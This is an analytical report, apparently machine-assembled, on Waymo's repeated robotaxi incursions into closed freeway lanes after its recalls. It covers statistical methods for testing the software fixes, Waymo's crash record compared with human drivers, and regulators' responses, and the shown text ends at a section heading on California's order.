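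On the evidence so far, the June remedy most likely left part of the original defect in place. The closures at Burlingame and on 9 November sound ordinary, so a new kind of closure is probably not the main explanation. The only evidence that a later release caused the failures is a precedent and a plausible date, though a release may have made the remaining defect worse. The replays could easily show that this judgement is wrong.

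### Gates, school buses and floods

The June recall was Waymo's sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Three of Waymo's other recalls also involved cars that kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled software on 1,212 vehicles that could collide with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier, citing seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or responded to it. These causes resemble the two in the June recall, though Waymo did not mention a conflict between priorities in 2025.

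Waymo released the software for gates and chains on 7 November 2024 and had it on every car by 26 December. The last of the nine collisions happened between those dates, so it is unclear whether that car already had the new version. Waymo told NHTSA that the release had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no rate. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until May 2025, more than four months after the last installation.

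The school-bus recall explicitly describes a conflict between priorities, in which the rule against blocking priority vehicles outweighed the rule to stay put. Waymo's remedy reversed that order. Its June remedy for construction zones was similar, giving those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards.

The conflict in May was harder to resolve, however. Waymo can safely tell a car to stay stopped for a school bus even if it blocks another vehicle, because this causes only a short delay. At a lane closure, both rules exist to prevent injuries, so Waymo has to balance them, and that balance can shift when another part of the software changes. The Phoenix incursions don't fit this pattern. By Waymo's account, those cars hadn't recognised the ramp closure signs, so no rules were in conflict.

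The flood recall of May 2026 concerned cars that detected flooding and still drove into it. On roads with higher speed limits, Waymo's cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. Waymo left the cause blank in its report to NHTSA. Stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, so a rule against it may have outweighed the rule to avoid floodwater. The limitation to faster roads suggests that this danger affected the software's decision. But the software could equally have misjudged the depth of the water.

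When Waymo recalled 3,791 systems over flooding, it had only map and weather restrictions in place, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Its November restrictions on freeway driving were a similar stopgap.

### The school-bus recall query

School buses are the closest parallel to the freeway closures, because in both cases cars repeated the behaviour after Waymo had told NHTSA that every affected system had the remedy. Waymo finished installing the school-bus update on 17 November 2025. It believed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more violations to NHTSA that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software. In a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka,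 2025), NHTSA cited 19 violations that the district had documented and asked whether Waymo had put a fix in place.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, but it has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) pointed out.

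The share of violations that came after the remedy depends heavily on the length of each period. There were about nine weeks of school between mid-September 2025, when most cars had the faulty release, and 17 November, and about 36 between then and the start of the query. Even if the weekly number of violations had fallen by 70%, more than half of the total would still have come after the remedy. NHTSA may also have counted earlier violations, which would change this calculation.

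Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If the violations also stopped then, those after the remedy all happened within about 13 school weeks. In that case, their weekly number could have fallen by at most about a third in the months after the remedy, and something Waymo did later probably stopped them. But citations are an incomplete measure, since Waymo's first known violation didn't lead to one.

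At least one of the later school bus violations had a different cause from the defect that Waymo's recall addressed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and drove on when the agent answered "No". The software had done what the remedy required until the agent answered incorrectly. Five other vehicles, none described as automated, also passed the bus.

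Some of the autumn incursions could have had a separate cause, such as a mistake in a closure notice or in advice from remote staff. In the school bus cases, Waymo published a specific cause, so investigators can check whether each later violation had the same one. They can't yet do this for the May and autumn incursions because Waymo hasn't given a specific cause for each car.

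## How can a fix be shown to work before the cars return?

Waymo has to decide when its next remedy is good enough for driverless cars to use freeways again. Incursions are rare, so a remedy that doesn't work can look successful for months, as the June remedy did. A convincing test needs a large number of varied closures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails at a share p of closures, and every closure is a separate test. The chance that it passes one is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes N in a row is (1 − p)^N. To find a 95% upper bound on p after N clean passes, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

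(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support an upper bound of 1 failure in 10,000 closures, the cars need about 30,000 clean passes. A thousand is too few, because a system that fails once in 10,000 closures has a 90% chance of getting through a thousand without an error. The table shows the chance of a clean run for three illustrative failure rates.

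| Actual failure rate | 1,000 passes | 10,000 passes | 30,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 closures may be too high. If the fleet passed 1,000 freeway closures a day, a car would drive into one every ten days on average.

With one incursion in N passes, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 / N, so the cars would need about 47,000 passes to support the same claim, assuming the software stays the same. If the engineers change it to correct the failure, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, have to start counting again.

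Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before launch.

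Waymo now drives on that scale, with more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). But freeway miles without a closure don't show how a car handles cones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

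The number of closures the cars get through safely is a better measure than the number of miles they drive. Waymo has published one such figure, saying in May that its cars safely navigated construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", according to SFist. At that rate, they would get through 30,000 in three days. But the figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets, and most of the zones were probably on city streets.

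It is also unclear how Waymo counts construction zones. If a car logs a zone only when it detects one, the total omits every zone it misses, including the ones it drives into. A fair count needs a list of zones that doesn't depend on the car's detections, such as one drawn from road agency notices or human review of recorded video.

### Many cars at one closure

The rule of three assumes that each pass is an independent test, but cars with the same software tend to repeat each other's mistakes. All 13 spring incursions happened on three dates.

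Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If m cars pass each closure, and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then

effective number of tests = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 20 cars pass through each of 1,500 closures without a failure, that makes 30,000 clean passes. The number of independent tests they count as depends on r, the correlation between outcomes at the same closure. If r is 0, they count as 30,000 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If r is 0.1, they count as about 10,300 tests, and the bound is roughly 1 in 3,400. If r is 1, they count as only 1,500 tests, and the bound is 1 in 500.

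The true value of r must lie between the extremes. A truck may hide the arrow board from one car and not the next, so two cars can have different results at the same closure. Waymo could estimate r by counting how many of its cars passed closures that others entered. Nobody outside the company has those numbers, even for the Bay Area on 18 May.

Separate closures can also be nearly identical, such as when one contractor sets out the same cones on the same stretch ten nights in a row. A hundred thousand passes in dry Phoenix would be limited evidence about a wet night in Miami. So if Waymo publishes a success rate, it should report the number of passes, the number of different closures, and where they were.

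### Replaying recorded drives

The quickest way to reject a bad fix is to test it on recordings of the incursions it is supposed to prevent. If the new software still steers into the gap between the cones, it isn't ready. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because the engineers had already seen those scenes when they designed the fix. They could reserve some recordings for the final test, but 24 incursions on perhaps seven or eight days leave few to spare.

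Waymo can also replay the far more numerous closures its cars passed safely. This would show whether the new software makes errors where the old software did well, or now brakes for a few cones on the shoulder.

A recording contains only what the sensors captured from the path the car took. If the new software brakes or changes lanes earlier, the test needs views that no camera recorded. Waymo acknowledges that simulators which purely reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which presents another company's driving simulator, describes the same weakness in scenes that are new or change quickly. Stopping the car inside the closure departs much further from the recording than keeping it in its lane for two more seconds, because the traffic and the work trucks would have reacted differently too.

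### Simulating new closures

In February, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator in which the scene responds to the car, so engineers can see what the car does after a mistake. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments.

Engineers can control the Waymo World Model through driving inputs, the layout of the scene or a written prompt. They could change a simulated lane closure from day to night, add rain and place a truck in the next lane. The system can also turn ordinary video, such as dashcam footage, into simulated camera and lidar data. Drivers have filmed many traffic breaks, including the one on Interstate 280, so Waymo could use their footage to test its software on police manoeuvres its own cars have never encountered.

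A simulator like this could easily produce 30,000 passes, but 30,000 variations on a few layouts have the same problem as 20 cars at one closure. The results also depend on how closely the simulated cones match real ones. Stopping from 65 mph takes about 120 metres, so software that recognises clean, evenly spaced cones from 250 metres in simulation will have plenty of room to stop there, but it won't on a real freeway if it recognises scuffed cones from only 100 metres.

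When Waymo announced the system, it gave no measure of how closely its simulated scenes match real roads. One of its examples shows a car getting around a stopped vehicle in fast freeway traffic, but none shows a construction zone. Waymo may have such evidence internally, but unless it publishes it, outsiders can't judge how well a simulated success rate at closures would predict performance on a real freeway.

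Waymo could check how well its simulations match the road by recreating closures its cars have already passed and comparing the distances at which the software recognised each one in simulation and in reality. This uses data from every pass, not only the rare failures. If the recognition distance averages 300 metres with a standard deviation of 60, and follows a bell curve, it will fall below 120 metres about once in 740 closures. A pass-or-fail test would need about 2,200 closures without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high, whereas a few hundred measured distances would give a rough estimate of the rate. However, the cases that matter most, such as a truck hiding the whole taper, are the least likely to follow the curve. Measured distances can therefore reveal a weak fix early, but they can't prove that a fix is safe.

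The greater difficulty is a closure that nobody thought to simulate. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a common way to estimate total risk, which is to multiply three quantities for each scenario and add up the results:

risk = sum of (exposure × chance of a crash × severity of the crash)

This sum leaves out closures that nobody thought to simulate, and those can account for most incursions. Suppose the simulated layouts cover 99.9% of real closures, and the car fails at 1 in 100,000 of those but at half of the remaining 0.1%. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in 2,000, and 98% of the failures come from layouts missing from the simulation.

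### Staging closures on a test track

On a closed course, Waymo can test its cars with real cones, sensors and brakes at 65 mph in the dark without endangering a road crew. Dummies can stand in for workers. A driver in another vehicle can cut towards the Waymo car as it passes a gap in the cones, to see whether the Waymo still moves into the closed lane.

Track testing is slow. At ten passes an hour, 30,000 would take 375 eight-hour days. Engineers also choose the layouts, so track tests, like simulations, can miss ones they didn't think to include.

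A track is better suited to testing what a car does once it is inside a closed lane. The June remedy was supposed to make cars slow down there, and Waymo can start a car behind the cones repeatedly. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure would support an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the chance that the car fails to slow. Even if the car also entered only 1 closure in 10,000, Waymo could not multiply the two rates to conclude that it drives on at speed through one closure in a million, because a car that missed the cones on the way in may fail to slow down for the same reason. The 300 runs should therefore concentrate on layouts that the software has previously missed, since those are the ones it will be driving through.

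Waymo's earlier freeway testing is a reason for caution about such results. Besides running track and simulation tests, the company had given employees and guests freeway rides for more than a year before the public launch, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Either this testing didn't expose the construction-zone defect, or the company didn't recognise how serious it was.

### Driving with specialists

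The supervised driving that Waymo has continued during the November pause is the best available way to look for unknown failures, because real roads have closures that no engineer anticipated.

Supervised driving can also give a false sense of progress. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes a passage from The Verge saying that the industry long assumed freeways would be easier than cities because they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, notes that Google's self-driving project could already navigate freeways under supervision by 2013. He considers supervised freeway driving fairly easy and removing the driver very difficult. If a supervised car fails at one closure in 10,000, the specialist briefly takes the wheel and nobody is in danger. At the same failure rate, a driverless fleet sends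 cars towards road crews several times a month.

After a takeover, engineers also can't see what the car would have done on its own. If a specialist steers away two seconds before reaching the cones, the car might have corrected itself or driven through them. Engineers have to simulate those two seconds, so even this evidence depends partly on the simulator. They could instead count every takeover near a closure as a failure, which is more cautious but makes the fix look worse than it is.

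Supervised driving may also test too few different closures. If 100 supervised cars each pass ten closures a night, they make 30,000 passes in a month. But if they share 50 closures on any given night and each closure lasts five nights, the month contains only 300 different closures. If cars always do the same thing at the same closure, a month without failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 100, which is far too weak to justify a return. Waymo could do much better by sending the cars to as many different closures as possible, in every area where it plans to offer freeway trips, instead of letting them drive ordinary routes.

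### Returning in stages

Even a well-tested fix can fail on the road, so the size of the first deployment matters. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how the company limits the risk of a new release. Waymo can install the software on part of the fleet first, cap the total miles, shift miles between cities and exclude difficult conditions from the operational design domain.

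A cap limits how many closures the cars encounter. If they fail at 1 closure in 1,000, a first week with 500 closures would produce half an incursion on average, and a week of full service with 7,000 would produce seven. But 500 passes without an incursion would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 167, even if every pass is an independent test. The company would need about 3,000 such passes to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, and it should not expand much before then.

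A gradual return also needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop. Waymo brought its cars back gradually in the summer, but it never said how many closures they had to pass at each stage or what would end the trial. If one incursion had been enough to suspend driverless freeway trips, the cars would have been off the freeways from about 1 October, and up to ten of the autumn's eleven incursions wouldn't have happened.

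Under such a strict rule, even a very good system that failed once in 100,000 closures would be suspended about every 100 days if the fleet passed 1,000 closures a day. That seems acceptable soon after two recalls for similar behaviour, and Waymo could relax the rule as the evidence grew.

### What Waymo's release criteria would catch

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies the same analysis to "safety-relevant software updates" as to new cities and new vehicles. The June remedy should therefore have gone through Waymo's full review. Favarò and colleagues set out the review's twelve criteria. The table lists the seven most relevant to closed lanes, with a judgement on whether each would catch a car entering a closed lane without hitting anything.

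| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Would it catch the incursion? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Whether the car avoids crashes in conflicts that other road users start | Probably not |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers | Only if the car nearly hits something |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops and slowing, especially near fast roads | No |
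| Rules of the road | How often the car obeys priority rules, per mile or per encounter | Yes, if closures are a priority |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Yes, if the layout is on the list |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug | Yes, once someone has reported it |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service | Yes, but after the incursion |

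The criterion on rules of the road fits best, because Waymo can count a failure whenever a car enters a closed lane, whether or not it hits anything. The company has tested this kind of compliance for years, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using staged scenarios, simulation and road driving to do so, including for rules the cars rarely encounter. But the success rate is accurate only if the count of encounters includes closures that the car never recognised.

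Collision avoidance testing could even favour the behaviour that led to Waymo's June recall. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver and scores each on collisions and injuries. In the earlier example of a truck drifting towards the car, a car that escapes through the cones into an empty lane scores well because it avoids the collision. It would score badly only if the test designers had put a worker or a parked truck in that lane. The criterion on impeded progress could also favour this behaviour, since a car that slows for every doubtful row of cones may exceed its target for unnecessary slowing.

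Such conflicts are presumably why Waymo uses twelve criteria instead of a single score. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet add up all the risks numerically, so Waymo's leaders weigh the results together. They leave out the numerical targets, arguing that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. This is reasonable for a general paper, but for a specific recall it means outsiders can't tell whether the June software passed comfortably, passed narrowly or was never scored on freeway closures.

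The people who judge the evidence all work for Waymo. Specialists in each method recommend targets and report results, and a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation. The Safety Board, which also decided on the June recall, then approves both the targets and the release. Separate Waymo staff challenge the reasoning.

Waymo hasn't disclosed what testing it did before the cars returned on 25 June, even in its amended report to NHTSA. The company may have tested the remedy thoroughly and still missed what went wrong in the autumn, or it may have tested mainly the layouts from the spring.

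### Koopman on rare surprises

Koopman doubts the way Waymo checks its quick fixes. After three had failed, he asked what had changed to make anyone believe the next one would work. He also asked whether the difficulty comes from a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained model handles most of the steps from sensor data to steering. If so, even a small correction may need very broad testing because it could change other behaviour.

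He argues more broadly that unexpected situations will keep arising, so a company should not count on tracking every hazard as it appears. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that, as the service grew, Waymo's cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for.

Whether fixing unusual closures one by one can work depends on how many kinds there are, as Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Suppose 1 closure in 10,000 is unusual enough to make the software fail. A fleet that passes a million closures will then meet about 100 of these. If there are only ten kinds, each equally common, the fleet will meet each kind about ten times, and fixing them all will remove almost all of the failures. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, nearly all of the 100 closures will be different, and fixing every one will cut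 the failure rate by only about 1%.

Waymo could find out which situation it is in. A formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for code-breaking estimates the chance that the next closure will be of a kind the fleet has never met:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds met exactly once / closures passed

With ten kinds of odd closure, almost none would have turned up only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 10,000 kinds, about 99 would have turned up only once, so the estimate would be 99 in a million, or roughly the 1 in 10,000 the fleet started with. The estimate depends on how engineers sort closures into kinds, but its trend would still be informative. Waymo's high-severity criterion already includes the rate at which new dangerous scenarios turn up, so the company probably collects similar data.

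### UL 4600 and the safety case

Koopman prefers a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. He led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that the standards body UL first published in 2020. Under UL 4600, a company has to state its claims, list the hazards it has considered, explain why its evidence is enough and have someone independent assess the argument. It must also keep checking the claims in service, using measures called safety performance indicators. The standard doesn't require a set number of test miles or a maximum failure rate.

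For freeway closures, one claim might be that the car stays out of any lane closed by a standard taper. The matching indicator would be the share of such closures that cars enter. The first incursion above the expected rate would count against the claim, even if nobody was hurt. The company would have to correct the software and also explain why its tests had missed the problem, which is the harder task for Waymo after the June remedy.

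Waymo has its own safety case. Favarò and colleagues mention UL's standard among the work that shaped the field, but they don't say that Waymo follows it. A safety case can also be weak, because it is only an argument and may leave out the same closures that engineers forgot to simulate. Its main advantage is that an outside assessor can see which claims rest on thousands of varied closures and which on a few dozen.

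This approach also prevents a good average from masking a specific dangerous behaviour. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Koopman described a tension between possible overall safety gains and particular unsafe acts, such as those that endanger schoolchildren. He said it will take years to learn how the overall statistics turn out at scale.

### Learning on the road

Waymo's best argument for returning before every doubt is settled is that it can use one car's mistake to update the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who misreads a taper teaches nobody else. Waymo (2023) made this case in an article on how its software learns from events across the fleet, noting that its cars together drive as much in days as a person does in a lifetime. In a statement that Wilkins quoted, the company described the November recalls as part of "validating and refining" its technology as it moves into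 more complex driving.

No simulator or track would have contained every odd closure on US freeways, and some will turn up only when thousands of cars are on the road. Reimer told Sataua that people expect these cars to work perfectly but shouldn't. He would like companies to be more open about the technology's limits. Publishing how often their cars fail at closures would make that easier.

Learning from deployment works only if what Waymo learns at one closure also helps at others, and the changes it made in April and June didn't keep its cars out of closed lanes. The people most at risk are road workers, who haven't agreed to take part and may not know that an approaching car has no driver. Waymo can learn many of the same things with specialists behind the wheel. Removing them adds more miles at lower cost, but Waymo can discover that a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one without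 doing so. Until supervised cars have passed thousands of different closures with very few takeovers, there is little reason to expose road crews to the next failure.

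## Does Waymo's crash record answer the concern?

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, and the company has relied on that record in earlier disputes, as Potter noted when reporting the California ban. The record is good evidence about city driving but much weaker evidence about closed freeway lanes, because it comes mostly from city miles and excludes incursions that don't end in a crash.

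### Waymo's figures and the human benchmark

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each kind of crash, the company gives the percentage reduction compared with human drivers and the number of crashes avoided. We can work out the crash counts from those two figures.

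| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The ranges come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. They leave out uncertainty in the human rate, which is small because that rate is based on billions of miles. The range for serious crashes is the widest because there were only three such crashes, but even its low end is a large reduction. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

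These ranges allow only for chance, and the result also depends on how Waymo builds the human benchmark. The company uses police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the kinds of road its cars use. It leaves out freeways. It then divides the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles people drove. Counting vehicles instead of crashes makes the comparison fair, because if two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles.

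Waymo makes two adjustments, and both raise the human injury rate. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, and correcting for this raises the rate by about 47% (1 / 0.68). Waymo also gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars do most of their driving. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), this raised the rate by 29% in data through July 2024.

Both adjustments are reasonable, and Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on them. The adjusted human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Removing both, at those values, would lower it to about 2, still three times Waymo's rate of 0.67.

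Another possible objection is that many of Waymo's cars have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%. That is a good answer, although it doesn't rule out a small effect from empty cars.

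### What outside researchers found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

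That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate for injury crashes alone was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. By city, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

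This study can't settle the question about freeways, because it ended almost a year before Waymo's public freeway rides began. Teoh and his colleagues also limit their results to the driverless operation they studied. They needed Waymo's mileage figures, which companies don't have to publish. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a comparison of the kinds of crash that automated and human drivers have, makes the same point about earlier studies of crash rates.

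A review of individual crashes also favours Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines the company's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, for example stopping where they shouldn't have. Driving into a closed lane at speed is the opposite mistake, and none of the known cases ended in a crash that such a review would include.

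### The case for letting the cars drive on freeways

Nobody has reported a collision or an injury from any of the 24 incursions, and Rivers reports that Waymo says there were none in the autumn. The cars may have avoided people and trucks inside the closed lanes even when they did not identify the lanes as closed.

Taking Waymo's cars off the road can also cause injuries, because some riders will switch to human-driven cars. At the rates above, a million miles of human driving on city streets produce 3.1 more injury crashes than a million Waymo miles. The difference is smaller if riders switch to their own cars, which don't drive empty between trips. Half a million miles in private cars would replace a million Waymo miles and produce about 1.9 injury crashes, nearly three times the 0.67 from the Waymo miles.

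Waiting for a perfect system can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the release of automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers, and found that releasing them early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an organisation of state safety officials, argues in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills people. He wants regulators and the public to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by one viral video.

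A rough calculation supports this view. If each of the 24 incursions had carried a 1% risk of a serious crash, they would have caused 0.24 serious crashes on average, compared with the 55 that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided.

But Waymo avoided most or all of those 55 crashes on city streets, where its cars are still driving. A freeway pause gives up only the benefit of freeway trips and of any other trips riders stop taking with Waymo because they take longer. To judge the pause, we would need to know how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways.

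### Freeway miles in the record

Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage. It says it has "limited miles on freeways", so it analyses only surface streets and plans a separate freeway comparison once it has driven enough freeway miles. It is unclear from the data page whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. Even if they do, they cover only about six months of public freeway rides before the May pause, and nothing from the autumn.

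The city results are an uncertain guide to freeways because Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes compared with 404 expected, a reduction of 96%. The reduction was 48% for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected.

Freeways have no ordinary intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists. If we count only the crash types common on freeways (rear-end, sideways, single-vehicle, secondary and motorcycle crashes), Waymo's cars had 133 injury crashes compared with 407 expected. That is a 67% reduction, which is still large but well short of 82%. These crashes happened at city speeds, so the true freeway figure could be better or worse.

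Human drivers also crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, which leaves Waymo fewer crashes to avoid. Its cars may well be safer than human drivers on freeways overall, but the published data can't show it.

### What an average can hide

Even a fatal crash at a construction zone would barely change Waymo's headline figure. If one of the spring incursions had killed a road worker and Waymo had counted it, its serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and its reported reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 93%. If all 13 spring incursions had ended in serious crashes, Waymo could still have reported 72% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but no regulator would accept 13 such crashes on the basis of that average.

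The record also leaves out any crash a Waymo might cause without being touched. Waymo excludes these crashes to match police data, which omit vehicles that weren't hit. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto Highway 101, south of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo.

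The same could happen at a closed lane if a work truck swerved to avoid a Waymo and hit someone else. The rule is fair for comparing Waymo with human drivers, since it applies to both, but it is a poor measure of the danger of a car being somewhere it shouldn't be.

### How much 24 incursions without a crash can prove

The lack of crashes is reassuring only if dangerous incursions would probably have caused at least one. The table shows the chance that 24 independent incursions would all end without a serious crash, for different levels of risk per incursion.

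| Risk of a serious crash per incursion | Expected serious crashes in 24 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.024 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.24 | 79% |
| 5% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 8% |

A 1% risk of a serious crash would be alarming for a single manoeuvre, but 24 incursions at that risk would still end without one about four times out of five. By the same method as the rule of three, the absence of a serious crash in 24 incursions rules out only risks above about 12% per incursion, at 95% confidence.

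Even that bound is too generous to Waymo, because several cars may have entered the same closure under the same conditions. If the workers were all at the far end of the lane, every car that entered would have missed them. Counting each of the roughly seven days with incursions as one test raises the upper bound to about 35%. The true risk is probably far lower, since Waymo's cars are good at braking for people they can see, but the lack of crashes doesn't show that the risk is that low.

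How much the incursions add to Waymo's overall risk depends on its freeway mileage and the chance that an incursion causes a serious crash. The known facts are compatible with a chance of either 1% or 10%. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 5 million freeway miles during the 40 days of autumn incursions. At 1%, the 11 incursions would add 0.022 serious crashes per million freeway miles, which is twice Waymo's overall rate of about 0.011 but a tenth of the human rate on city streets. At 10%, they would add 0.22, slightly more than that human rate.

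### Road workers and human drivers

Construction zones are dangerous with human drivers too. In the early 2020s, US construction zones had roughly 100,000 crashes a year, which killed about 900 people in each of 2022 and 2023. Most of the dead were drivers and passengers. Around 100 workers a year die at road construction sites, some of them hit by their own crew's vehicles.

Worker deaths are so rare per mile that we can't learn much about them from Waymo's record. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, a figure Waymo also uses. That works out to about one road worker killed by traffic or work vehicles for every 32 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect 0.0085 worker deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If its cars were a hundred times as dangerous to road workers as human drivers are, we would still expect less than one death, with a 43% chance of none.

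Comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes would be more informative. People also do this when they are drunk, looking at their phones, or following the wrong line of cones. If they do it more often than Waymo's cars, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars could make road crews safer even before the company fully fixes the problem.

That comparison can't be made at present because it requires the number of closures each group passed as well as the number it entered, and Waymo has published only its incursions. Human incursions are also hard to count, because crash databases don't record a driver who enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything. A contractor might note such a near miss, but many drivers will leave before anyone can record it.

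Waymo could still learn much more from its 24 incursions. Its sensors should have recorded how fast each car was going, how far it drove inside the closure and how close it came to the nearest worker. A car that slowed to 10 mph and stopped 200 metres from the crew is very different from one that passed within two metres of them at 60 mph, but Waymo's crash statistics count both as zero.

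## What did regulators require, and what can they check?

California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways until the company shows they can handle construction zones. In June, the federal regulator, NHTSA, let Waymo decide for itself when its remedy was ready, and the cars then entered closed lanes eleven more times. Neither regulator has said publicly how often a car may fail at a closure and still be safe enough to drive on a freeway.

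### California's order of 11 November

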